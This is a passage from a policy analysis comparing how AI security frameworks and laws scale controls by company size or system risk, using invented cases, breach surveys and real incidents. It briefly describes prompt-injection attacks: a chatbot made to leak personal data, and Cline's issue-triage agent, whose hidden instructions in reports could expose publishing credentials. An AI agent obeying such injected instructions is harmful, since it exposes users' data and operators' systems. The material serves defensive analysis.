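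The Texas example shows that lawmakers can draft such rules too broadly, but not that they have to. The argument about training is stronger, especially for theft, because a thief can copy a model before it has any use for a regulator to classify. The triage assistant's safety, though, depends mainly on whether someone can change its urgency ratings and whether a nurse would notice, and no rule about the model's developer can settle either. The two kinds of law protect against different failures, so the Business Software Alliance makes a good case for adding rules on high-risk uses but a weak one for dropping the rules on developers.

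### What a narrow scope achieves

The main practical argument for covering only large developers is that regulators have few people who understand frontier AI. If a law covers five to ten companies, officials can read every framework carefully and notice when one company's security falls behind the others. If it covers hundreds, they may only check that forms are complete. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore consider it a priority not to spread this expertise too thinly. New York also charges the large developers it covers for the cost of running its programme, so startups don't pay for it.

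A narrow scope also makes it easier for new companies to compete. Even Chilson, who objects to the logic of the exemption, accepts that expensive compliance could protect established developers from challengers. Anthropic, which the law covers, supported the exemption, arguing that smaller companies are less likely to build powerful models and shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens.

Anthropic also argued that SB 53 would make what it and other leading developers already did a legal duty, so that competition wouldn't push them to do less. This is a fair argument for binding rules, but the immediate gain in security is probably small if those developers were already doing what the law requires. The law also didn't remove the competitive pressure completely, since Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect.

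The narrow scope works best while dangerous models remain expensive, and California has a procedure for checking whether they do. By January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. But the department can only advise, because lawmakers removed an earlier provision that let the attorney general change the scope by regulation. The law also requires the department to keep the "large" class for well-resourced developers. If a small company trains a dangerous model next year, the legislature will probably have to pass a new law to make that company explain how it protects the weights.

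## Three AI systems sorted under each approach, and ways to combine the approaches

California gives a small company with a dangerous model only light duties, but another framework could put the same company in its top tier. Three invented cases show where the frameworks disagree:

- A twelve-person company sells a coding agent that can write to the code repositories of 40,000 customers. The company rents the underlying model from a large developer.
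- A retailer with 30,000 employees has bought a chatbot that answers staff questions about its leave policy. The chatbot can't see anyone's records or change anything.
- A developer with 200 employees and $50 million in revenue has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations and hasn't released the weights.

| | Coding agent | Leave chatbot | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS Controls | IG1 by size | IG3 | IG2 by size, IG3 by data |
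| AISVS | Level 3 | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| RAND | No level | No level | SL3 or higher |
| SB 53 | No duties | No duties | Basic duties only |

### How each framework sorts the three systems

Under the CIS Controls, the twelve-person company's size puts it in IG1, though CIS also considers risk profile, which could move it up. The retailer belongs in IG3, with all 153 safeguards, because it employs security specialists and holds customers' payment data. The chatbot doesn't affect this. The 200-person developer is harder to place. It has several departments, which suggests IG2, but unreleased weights are extremely sensitive data, which suggests IG3.

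Under OWASP's AISVS, the coding agent and the new model are both in Level 3 because they are high-value targets. The chatbot fits Level 1 because it is an internal tool and this version can't look up anyone's records. The standard covers a system's whole life, from data collection and training to retirement, so it applies to the new model even before it has users.

RAND's levels don't cover the coding agent or the chatbot, because neither company holds secret weights. Nevo and colleagues consider the misuse of legitimate access to a model important, but left it out of their study. They also don't assign levels to particular models. SL3 seems a sensible minimum for the new model, since criminals and insiders would both have reason to steal it. SL4 would suit it better if a foreign state wanted it.

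RAND makes no allowance for the developer's size. SL3 calls for staff who monitor sensitive uses of the weights, an elite outside team to attack the system, and a security team that has dealt with state-backed hackers. Even much larger companies may not have all of this. The speaker in the undated talk *Security* guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

SB 53 doesn't cover the twelve-person company or the retailer. The developer is above the compute threshold but has only a tenth of the revenue that would make it a large frontier developer, so it has the basic duties and needn't explain how it protects the weights. If its revenue passed $500 million in 2027, the heavier duties would start in 2028, because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. In *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), the legislature found that safety depends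 partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The law leaves most of that care voluntary for a developer with low revenue.

### Where the frameworks agree and where they reverse

The frameworks differ least on the new model. AISVS and RAND both call for strong protection, as do the CIS Controls if the developer counts its weights as sensitive data, but SB 53 does not.

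CIS and OWASP rank the two deployers in opposite order. CIS assigns the retailer almost three times as many safeguards as the twelve-person company, while OWASP puts the retailer's chatbot in its lowest level and the company's coding agent in its highest. Part of the difference arises because CIS classifies organisations and OWASP classifies systems. The retailer's 153 safeguards also protect its tills, payroll and customer records, so it should probably have them whatever its chatbot does.

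Of the four frameworks, only AISVS clearly calls for strong security around the coding agent, and AISVS is voluntary. RAND and SB 53 do not cover it because they focus on model developers. A policymaker who adopted only those two would cover the most capable models but leave out one of the most far-reaching applications.

### Four ways to combine them

A framework can scale controls on more than one basis. This table applies four possible combinations to the three cases and adds a RAND level wherever a company has secret weights to protect.

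| Combination | Coding agent | Leave chatbot | New model | Who pays most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum for everyone, plus controls by system risk | IG1 and Level 3 | IG1 and Level 1 | IG1, Level 3 and SL3 | The two smaller companies |
| The higher of the size tier and the system tier | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 and SL3 | All three, with the least benefit for the retailer |
| Full security duties, lighter paperwork for small firms | Level 3, short forms | Level 1, full forms | Level 3 and SL3, short forms | The two smaller companies, but slightly less |
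| Controls inherited from providers | Company still secures the agent | Vendor does most of the work | Developer still secures the weights | Providers, then their customers through prices |

### A minimum for everyone, plus controls by system risk

This combination would mostly join two existing lists, because CIS already tells every enterprise to start with IG1 and OWASP's AISVS has a Level 1 for every AI system. Each company would complete IG1, then add the AISVS level that fits each of its AI systems.

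The chatbot would add little work for the retailer. The retailer's payment systems would still need much more than IG1, but because of their own risk, not because the company has 30,000 employees. The twelve-person company would have to reach Level 3 and would bear the cost first. If this cost $400,000 a year, it would come to more than $33,000 per employee but only $10 per customer. A company with many paying customers can spread the cost of securing its product among them, so the burden is less unreasonable than the headcount suggests. Spreading the cost would be much harder for a company that gives its agent away.

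The 200-person developer does not have that many customers yet, so its investors would probably pay for SL3. They have already funded a very large training run, and SL3 would protect that investment.

The weakness of this combination is that everything above the minimum depends on the system's rating. If the twelve-person company rated its agent as an ordinary production system, it would stop at Level 2, and nothing else in the framework would correct the mistake.

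### The higher of the size tier and the system tier

A framework could guard against a bad rating by assigning two tiers and using the higher one:

tier = max(size tier, system tier)

If IG1 to IG3 and AISVS Levels 1 to 3 both count as tiers 1 to 3, the coding agent gets max(1, 3) = 3, the chatbot gets max(3, 1) = 3, and the new model gets max(2, 3) = 3. The rule therefore no longer separates a leave chatbot from an agent that can rewrite thousands of products. Many other systems would also reach the top tier. If a third of all systems were in the top tier by size and a third by use, and the two were unrelated, the rule would put 56% of systems there.

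The retailer would get the least security for its money, because it would have to apply Level 3 to a chatbot that can only answer questions, and its security staff would have less time for the payment systems. The twelve-person company would pay as much as it would under the previous rule, and its customers would be no safer.

Under this rule, a large company couldn't escape the top tier by underrating a system, because size is easy to check. Strong controls would already be in place if the retailer later connected the chatbot to payroll. But the more worrying mistake in these cases is a small company underrating its system, and the rule gives no extra protection against that because the company's size tier is also low.

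### Full security duties, lighter paperwork

The EU takes roughly this approach to high-risk systems. The security duties still have to depend on risk, or the leave chatbot would need the same defences as the coding agent. The size of the company affects only how much it has to write down.

The twelve-person company would need every Level 3 control that applied to its agent, but could describe them on a short form. This would save some money without weakening the agent's defences, but it wouldn't reduce the largest cost, which is building and operating the controls. Customers and regulators would have less evidence to examine, although logs and test results could replace some of the missing documents.

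This combination would be stricter for the 200-person developer than California's current law. When lawmakers exempted smaller developers from publishing a plan under SB 53, they also exempted them from the security duty. Under the EU's method, the developer would have to protect its weights but could explain how in a few pages, which seems a better trade-off.

### How the AI Controls Matrix divides the work

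A small company can also leave some controls to the companies that supply its model and computing. This only works if everyone knows who does what. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is a catalogue of controls for cloud-based AI that includes information on which party owns each control. It has five roles:

| Role | Main work | In the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains and distributes models | The 200-person developer |
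| Cloud service provider | Supplies the infrastructure | Whoever hosts the systems |
| Orchestrated service provider | Runs platforms that connect models to a business's systems | Any agent platform the twelve-person company uses |
| Application provider | Builds applications for end users | The twelve-person company |
| AI customer | Uses AI services and applications | The retailer, and the coding agent's 40,000 customers |

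Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). A new model security domain has 13 controls covering model integrity, the protection of weights and security while a model runs. An organisation lists the AI systems it needs to protect, selects controls that suit its role and systems, puts them in place, and checks them with a questionnaire. The full questionnaire has 320 questions, which is a lot for twelve people, but a provider can publish one set of answers for all its customers.

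The Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate guidance for each role. In *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026), it asks platform providers to run untrusted plugins in isolation and monitor outgoing traffic for signs of theft. A small company that builds on such a platform gets both protections without having to develop them. The provider must also tell its customers which controls it operates and which they are responsible for. The provider typically handles the platform and its connections to suppliers, while the customer handles application security, user accounts and correct configuration.

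Evidence is supposed to pass down the same chain. The model provider gives the platform a security manifest for the model, and the platform adds its own records and passes the combined package to the application provider. The Alliance's guidance confusingly uses the abbreviation SSRM both for a model of shared responsibility and for supply chain security risk management, which is mostly about vetting suppliers. A company could vet its suppliers carefully and still not know which controls it has to operate itself.

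### What small deployers can't hand over

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, gives a worked example in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). An attacker uses prompt injection to make a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data:

- The model provider is accountable for how easily the model falls for the attack, and for documenting known weaknesses.
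- The platform provider is accountable for isolation that limits the damage.
- The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and restricting the data the chatbot can reach.
- The organisation that deploys the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and having a plan for incidents.

If an attacker hijacked the coding agent in the same way, the twelve-person company would be the application developer. It could rely on its suppliers to guard the weights, the data centre and perhaps the environment where the agent runs. But it would still have to control which repositories the agent can change, which credentials it holds and who approves its work, and these controls matter most to its customers.

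The company's share also grows as the agent becomes more independent. In CoSAI's scheme, the user is mainly accountable when a person starts every action. Once the agent carries out whole plans, accountability shifts to the application developer. For the most autonomous agents, the developer shares accountability with the agent platform's provider. This is hard to reconcile with CoSAI's principle that each activity has exactly one accountable party.

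More independent systems also need faster human intervention. In CoSAI's example, a senior operator has about a minute to pause an agent that breaches policy. Keeping one person on duty at all times requires at least five people working 40-hour weeks, almost half of the twelve-person company.

Limiting the agent to proposing changes would work best if someone else enforced the limit. If the service that hosts the repositories blocked any change the customer hadn't approved, a hijacked agent couldn't override it. The hosting service would pay to build this, and customers would have to spend time reviewing changes.

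The retailer would save the most work, although it needed the help least. CoSAI makes the vendor of a fully managed application responsible for the model, the safety systems and the infrastructure, leaving the retailer mainly to govern its data, set rules for staff and configure the chatbot. However, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits, and to consider whether independent assessments cover the customer's own settings.

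The 200-person developer has almost no one to inherit security controls from. A cloud company can supply guarded buildings and secure hardware, but the developer still decides who can access the weights and has to guard against its own insiders. It can't save money by choosing a less secure host, because SL3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the developer. Its costs would probably rise under this combination, since companies that build on its model would expect controls and evidence from it.

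Inheritance should still save money overall, because a provider can build a control once for thousands of deployers and recover the cost through its prices. But a single flaw at the provider would expose all of them.

### Questions of fact

Lighter paperwork and inherited controls affect how a company meets its tier, so a framework can add them to either of the first two combinations. On these three cases, the best choice seems to be a common minimum with extra controls by system risk, plus both of those forms of help. But the cases are invented, and whether the same choice would work for real organisations depends on four questions:

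- What can small organisations manage? If many can't complete even IG1, a common minimum will exist mostly on paper, and they will need more help from providers.
- How often do small organisations run AI systems with large reach? If they rarely do, size is a tolerable guide, and a few exceptions could cover companies like the one with the coding agent.
- Can anyone measure a system's risk reliably? If ratings are mostly guesswork, there is a better case for using facts that outsiders can check, such as headcount or revenue.
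- Do tiers work? If organisations don't reach their assigned tier, or the higher tiers don't prevent breaches, it matters much less how a framework assigns them.

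## What small organisations can afford, and how they fare

Survey data suggest that many small organisations haven't completed even IG1, partly because nobody there has security as a job.

### Who looks after security in a small company

The most detailed recent figures by organisation size come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commissioned this random survey of 2,112 businesses, which ran from August to December 2025.

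| | 1–9 staff | 10–49 staff | 50–249 staff | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses in the sample | 1,154 | 507 | 296 | 155 |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Has a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Has a board member responsible for security | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% |
| Reviews risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Uses an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

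The sample includes only 155 large businesses, so the figures in the last column could be off by about eight percentage points either way. Most of the differences between the smallest and largest businesses are much bigger than that.

DSIT asked to speak to the person most responsible for security in each business. In businesses with fewer than ten staff, only 3% of these people had an IT job, and more were owners or chief executives. In businesses with 10 to 49 staff, the person was most often an office manager. One proprietor had asked their grandchildren for advice but said they went "too deep".

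The survey doesn't measure IG1 directly, but some of its questions overlap with IG1's requirements. Most businesses had up-to-date malware protection (81%) and restricted administrator rights (73%). Only 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, and only 29% had a list of their critical assets. IG1 requires patching and inventories, so most UK businesses would probably need to do more to meet it. Among large businesses, 73% had the update policy and 70% had an asset list, but only 30% had acted in all ten areas of the government's main security guidance.

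Small businesses hire outside providers to do some of the security work they lack the staff for. A provider can watch a customer's systems at night, which a twelve-person company can't easily do itself. But a provider that manages laptops and email may know little about limiting what a coding agent can do, so the company would still have to decide on those limits itself.

Money is only part of the problem. Only 17% of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials, the government's certification scheme for basic security. Of the businesses that had seen government guidance, 46% did nothing in response. Some small businesses told DSIT that the guidance seemed written for larger ones and that they wanted simple step-by-step instructions. This supports the CIS approach of giving small organisations a short list and telling them where to start.

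Security practices for AI are rarer than basic controls. About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, and 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had security practices for its risks. Another 38% of the group planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

US evidence suggests that the smallest companies aren't always the worst placed. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, uses ratings of thousands of companies by CyberCube, a security ratings firm. Exposure to attack rises with revenue, but security scores are fairly high for tiny companies, lowest for those with revenue of $1 million to $10 million, and highest for the largest. The researchers think tiny companies score well mostly because they have little worth stealing, while the lowest-scoring companies are rich enough to attract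 attackers but can't afford strong defences. The ratings come from a model rather than inspections, so they are weaker evidence than the survey. But they suggest that a company like the one with the coding agent may need more help than a corner shop, even though CIS would put both in IG1 by size.

### How often attackers succeed against small companies

Small companies make up most ransomware victims, but they also make up nearly all companies, so raw counts can make them look more at risk than they are. (Ransomware locks up a victim's files or threatens to publish them until the victim pays.) Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), its annual Data Breach Investigations Report, found that about 96% of ransomware victims of known size had fewer than 1,000 employees. If 99.9% of all companies were that small, the other 0.1% would account for 4% of the victims, and a large company would be about 40 times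 as likely to be a victim as a small one.

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which covers more than 150,000 publicly known incidents, compares the number of incidents in each revenue class with the number of companies in that class. The ratio was 0.53 for companies with less than $10 million in revenue and 620 for those with more than $100 billion. The gap was wider around 2009, when the ratios were 0.24 and 3,600.

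The Cyentia Institute estimates that a company with less than $100 million in revenue is more than twice as likely to have an incident in a given year as it was 15 years ago. For companies above $100 billion, the chance fell by a third according to the body of the study, or by half according to its summary. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that criminals may have turned to easier victims, or that small companies went digital faster than they could protect themselves.

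The UK survey shows a much smaller gap between small and large businesses. In the past year, 42% of businesses with fewer than ten staff noticed a breach or attack, compared with 69% of large ones. The gap is smaller mainly because DSIT counts attempted attacks, including phishing emails, as well as successful ones. About half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing. In the same survey, 17% of the smallest businesses and 48% of large ones reported cyber crime, a narrower category.

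Both sources probably understate how often small companies suffer attacks. A small company with no monitoring tools may never notice an intruder, and DSIT gives this as a possible reason for the low figures. The Cyentia Institute relies on public records such as company filings, lawsuits and breach notices, and small private companies produce few of these. The Institute may also count an incident at a subsidiary against the parent company, which would inflate the figures for large companies.

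Some of the difference is real, though, because a company with 10,000 employees has far more people to trick, more systems to break into and more money to pay a ransom. Size is therefore a fair guide to how often the average company gets attacked, which is a point in favour of the CIS groups. It is a weaker guide for unusual small companies, such as the one with the coding agent.

### What an attack costs the victim

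Larger companies lose more money in an attack, but small ones can lose a larger share of their revenue. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* examined US cyber insurance claims for incidents from 2019 to October 2025. Its comparison by company size covers 24,873 claims.

| Annual revenue | Median loss | Loss in the worst 2.5% of claims | Worst 2.5% as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25 million | $38,000 | About $1 million or more | More than 7% |
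| $25 million to $250 million | $96,000 | Not given | Under 2% at the cut-off |
| Over $250 million | $283,000 | More than $22 million | Under 2% at the cut-off |

For a company with €2 million in revenue, a 7% loss would be €140,000, perhaps more than a year's profit. For a company with €200 million in revenue, a 2% loss would be €4 million, but the company would find it easier to borrow the money.

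Insurance claims aren't typical incidents. The Verizon study leaves out claims that paid nothing, usually because the loss was smaller than the deductible. It also leaves out companies without insurance, and in the UK only 8% of the smallest businesses have a dedicated cyber policy, compared with 32% of large ones. DSIT's survey is skewed the other way because it includes minor incidents. The median cost of a business's most disruptive incident was £0, and for businesses with fewer than 50 staff, the reported cost was only £4,000 even at the 95th percentile.

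The two sets of figures are compatible if most attacks on small companies cost almost nothing and a few are very expensive. This makes it hard for owners to judge the risk from experience. A company that had mostly been lucky could go ten years without a serious incident and conclude that its security was good.

Basic security controls would prevent many of these attacks. Ransomware groups mostly try many companies and attack the ones they can get into. Verizon found that stolen passwords played a part in 38% of the ransomware cases, and unpatched devices at the edge of a network in 29%. IG1 covers both passwords and patching, so a small company can greatly reduce its risk without a security department.

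### Has AI made small companies cheaper to attack?

AI has probably made small companies cheaper to attack, because it reduces the work needed for each victim. Suppose a criminal spends $1,000 worth of time researching a company and writing convincing messages to its staff, and one attempt in 50 succeeds. Each success must then bring in more than $50,000 to be worthwhile, which rules out many small companies. If AI reduces the cost to $50, each success must bring in more than $2,500, an amount almost any business could lose to a fake invoice.

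There is good evidence that attackers use AI, but less evidence that small companies have suffered more as a result. Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026) reports that, in the median case, attackers had researched or used generative AI for 15 attack techniques. This finding isn't specific to attacks on small companies.

Evidence on whether attacks are increasing is mixed. In the UK, the share of businesses with 10 to 49 staff that experienced phishing fell from 49% to 40% in two years, and ransomware became less common among businesses overall. But some of the people DSIT interviewed thought phishing had become more frequent and easier for attackers. The *Cyber Claims Report* from Chubb, a large insurer, found that claims per 100 policies rose by 86% between 2024 and 2025 among small and medium-sized customers in Europe and the UK.

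In the United States, the average claim from large companies doubled to about $4.4 million in 2025, while the average for smaller customers stayed stable, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). An insurer's claims depend partly on which customers it accepts, so these figures from one insurer are weak evidence about companies in general.

The rise in incidents at small companies also began long before criminals had useful AI models, so AI can't explain most of it. But the UK interviews ended in December 2025, and AI models have become far more capable since, so a fall in phishing up to then is weak evidence about the risk now.

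### What compliance costs as a share of revenue

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports that the European Commission expects the AI Act to add €23,850 to €40,400 in compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. The estimate covers all the high-risk duties, of which security is only one, and the article, a secondary source, doesn't break it down.

The other estimate is for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which the US Defense Department checks how its contractors protect sensitive information. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that an outside assessment at Level 2, the middle level, would cost a small contractor nearly $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000 over three years, including yearly confirmations that the company still complies. These figures exclude the security measures themselves because earlier rules already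 required them.

The table converts dollars at Mills's rate of $1.12 to the euro.

| | Estimated cost | Company with €2 million in revenue | Company with €200 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, one high-risk system | €23,850 to €40,400 | 1.2% to 2.0% | 0.01% to 0.02% |
| CMMC Level 2 assessment, three years | About €94,000 (small) or €105,000 (larger) | 4.7%, or 1.6% a year | 0.05%, or 0.02% a year |

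If the smaller company made a 5% profit, the estimated AI Act cost for a single system would be 24% to 40% of its annual profit. The cost of one system would be negligible for the larger company, although it might have twenty systems.

The CMMC figures also help show how much of the compliance burden is fixed, a question the EU's lawmakers left open. The department estimates that a larger contractor will pay only about 12% more than a small one for the same assessment, which suggests that most of the cost of being assessed doesn't depend on size.

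The Commission's cost range is probably too low for a new AI company. Mills says the range applies to systems that already have to meet product-safety and quality-management rules, and that other systems will cost more. A twelve-person company building a tool to sort job applications would usually have no quality-management system. The EU's simpler forms for small firms should reduce the cost, but by an unknown amount. The postponement to December 2027 gives companies more time to pay but doesn't lower the cost. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the EU's changes more cosmetic than real.

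A small company also can't count on recovering this spending by avoiding breaches. The Cyentia Institute puts a typical company's chance of a significant incident at 9.3% a year. Even if every incident cost 7% of revenue, about as much as the worst 2.5% of small companies' insurance claims, the expected loss would be 0.65% of revenue a year. For the company with €2 million in revenue, that is €13,000, while the CMMC assessment alone would cost about €31,000 a year.

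A small company that considered only its own losses would therefore patch its software, turn on two-factor authentication and stop well short of an outside assessment. This is reasonable for most small companies, but not for the twelve-person company, because a breach there would mainly hurt its customers.

### How companies behave near a size limit

Any rule that starts at a certain size gives companies a reason to stay below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws apply once a company has 50 employees. For example, it must set up a works council, a committee of staff representatives that managers have to consult. The economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied French companies from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. They estimated that the rules cost companies the same as a 2.3% tax on labour, and that the economy lost 3.4%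 of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could have fallen freely to offset the cost.

A 2.3% tax on labour costs is similar in size to the estimated cost of complying with the AI Act. A company with 49 employees who cost €50,000 each would pay about €56,000 a year in tax, while compliance for one high-risk AI system would cost it an estimated €23,850 to €40,400. If the EU had applied its high-risk duties only to companies with 50 or more employees, some companies with several such systems would probably have stopped hiring at 49.

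California's SB 53, whose heavier duties start above $500 million in revenue, is much less likely to keep companies small. Suppose those duties cost a developer $2 million a year. That would be 0.4% of revenue at the threshold, while growing by 10% would bring in $50 million more. Investors in a frontier developer wouldn't accept slower growth to avoid writing a safety framework, so the threshold probably won't hold many companies back.

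Headcount limits would work worse for AI than they did in France. A French manufacturer that stopped at 49 workers usually had to give up some production. A software company can use AI agents for part of the work and keep adding customers, so it gives up much less by staying below the limit. Many software companies would stay below it without trying, like the twelve-person company that already serves 40,000 customers.

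Mandatory tiers could also create several jumps in obligations, where the French rules had one large one. If a government made the CIS groups compulsory and assigned them by headcount, hiring one person could move a company from IG1 to IG2 and more than double the number of safeguards it had to implement. The government could soften this by phasing in the new safeguards over a few years.

*More on SB 53* warns that large companies may also avoid size-based rules by outsourcing regulated activities to smaller, exempt companies. For instance, a bank could hire a startup to run an AI agent with access to customers' accounts, and weaker rules would then apply to the same risk. Assigning tiers by system risk prevents this because the agent would stay in the same tier no matter who ran it.

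Rules that apply to everyone can also hurt small companies by leading customers to drop them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and covers companies of almost every size. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated.

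The effect on AI suppliers may be slower and smaller, because a company that has built its work around a coding agent can't replace it as easily as a website can remove an advertising tool. But the motive is the same, since a buyer worried about its own liability will prefer a supplier that can show evidence of compliance. Mills reports that purchasing teams already consider how well AI suppliers comply with the law.

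In the UK, the share of large businesses that require their suppliers to hold a security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year. Over the same period, the share of businesses with 10 to 49 staff that held Cyber Essentials rose from 5% to 12%. DSIT doesn't show that one caused the other, but one small business said it was looking into certification only because clients were asking for it.

A legal exemption helps a small supplier less if its customers demand the evidence anyway. The supplier would save more if it could prepare that evidence once and use it for everyone who asks. In November 2025, CIS and CyberAcuView, an organisation that collects data for cyber insurers, released a free tool for this. It matches the IG1 safeguards to insurers' common questions, so a company that has completed IG1 can reuse the work when it applies for cover.

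## How often small organisations run AI systems with large reach

Some very small teams make AI software that millions of people or thousands of other products rely on, so a twelve-person company with a far-reaching agent is a realistic example. It is hard to say how common such teams are, since nobody seems to have counted them and the best-known ones drew attention because something went wrong.

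### Three small teams

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that runs on its user's own computer and connects to their messaging apps. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). By February, it had an estimated 2.3 million downloads in a month, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenClaw creator announces move to OpenAI* (2026).

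In late January, OpenClaw released a fix for a flaw that let a malicious web page take control of a user's assistant. Many users had also left their assistants open to the internet. It is unclear how much harm followed. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, describes data breaches and takeovers in several countries. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, which covers only the web-page flaw, found no confirmed widespread exploitation.

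Researchers then found many more flaws. The dataset in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) starts from 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May, nearly six a day. The total partly reflects how many people were looking. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), the first 73 came from one coordinated audit, and the pace rose as more researchers joined. But someone had to deal with each advisory, and a one-person project couldn't have kept up for long. In February, Steinberger agreed to join OpenAI, which promised to support OpenClaw under a foundation (Mijares Torres, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, 2026).

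LiteLLM is a software library that lets an application use more than 100 AI models through one interface. *LiteLLM*, an undated profile by the company's startup accelerator, Y Combinator, lists a team of ten and includes Adobe and Siemens among the users. Developers install the library 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of Python software.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the versions were available for about two and a half hours, with more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the time at about 40 minutes, and Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites an outside count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI hosts the library, so its figures are probably the best. The download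 counts don't show how many victims there were, because one company's automated systems can download the same library many times a day.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the attack to a third-party security scanner that attackers had compromised. LiteLLM ran the scanner in the same environment as its long-lived credentials for publishing new versions. The company replaced its credentials, paused releases, hired outside investigators, separated the parts of its release process and advertised for a security engineer.

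Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, has 11 to 50 employees, according to its investor Emergence Capital. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that the tool's installs grew from 1 million in March 2025 to 5 million in January 2026. Five million installs would be at least 100,000 per employee.

In December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent to sort users' problem reports. Anyone could file a report, and the agent had far more access than it needed, so hidden instructions in a report could eventually give an attacker the credentials for publishing Cline's software. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the researcher Adnan Khan warned the company on 1 January, but it did nothing until he published the flaw 39 days later. It then removed the agent within half an hour but, while replacing its credentials, deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the credential that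 still worked to publish an unauthorised version, which stayed up for about eight hours.

That version did no serious damage. It installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking, and affected only the command-line version of Cline. But whoever published it could have included much more harmful code.

### DeepSeek and Salesloft

The other two well-known cases are less clear examples of small organisations. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone could open without a password. Visitors had full control of the database, which held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz called DeepSeek a startup, and the trade groups that lobbied against SB 53 used it as their example of a small developer, but its headcount at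 the time is uncertain.

Salesloft is large by the standard of the UK government's survey, which counts any business with 250 or more employees as large. Gartner's *Salesloft*, a profile last updated in September 2024, lists 501 to 1,000 employees. Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer records. Drift held access tokens for those connections, so anyone who had the tokens could read the same data.

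The security firm Mandiant found that an intruder got into Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub in March 2025, later reached Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export data from customers' systems and searched it for more passwords and keys. Google knew of at least 700 victims, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on 20 August and took Drift offline for eleven days in September.

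The theft didn't depend on any weakness in Drift's AI model. The chatbot mattered because so many companies had connected it to their records.

### Would a different tier have helped?

All five systems would probably fit Level 3 of OWASP's AISVS, since each was a high-value target. A scheme based on organisation size would have spread them across its tiers. For each system, the table shows the CIS group that headcount alone would assign and the lowest group that includes the missing controls.

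| Case | Group by size | Main measures missing | Group where they start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | IG1 | Secure development | IG2 |
| LiteLLM | IG1 | Control of outside software, separate environments | IG2 |
| Cline | IG1 | A working process for vulnerability reports | IG2 |
| DeepSeek | IG1 or IG2 | Restricted access to data | IG1 |
| Salesloft | IG2 or IG3 | Restricted access, regular review of logs | IG1 and IG2 |

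The cases of the three smallest teams support the main objection to scaling by size. IG1 contains none of the CIS safeguards on application security, so each team could have implemented all of IG1 and still had the weakness that caused its problem. Only their own risk assessments could have moved them to a higher implementation group.

None of the three needed the top tier, though, because IG2 covers the missing measures. Some of these take little effort. For example, a developer can "pin" a library by naming the exact version to install instead of taking the newest. LiteLLM's own packaged server pinned the software it relied on, and customers who used that package were unaffected. Cline's agent also broke a Level 1 AISVS rule that limits the tools an agent may use.

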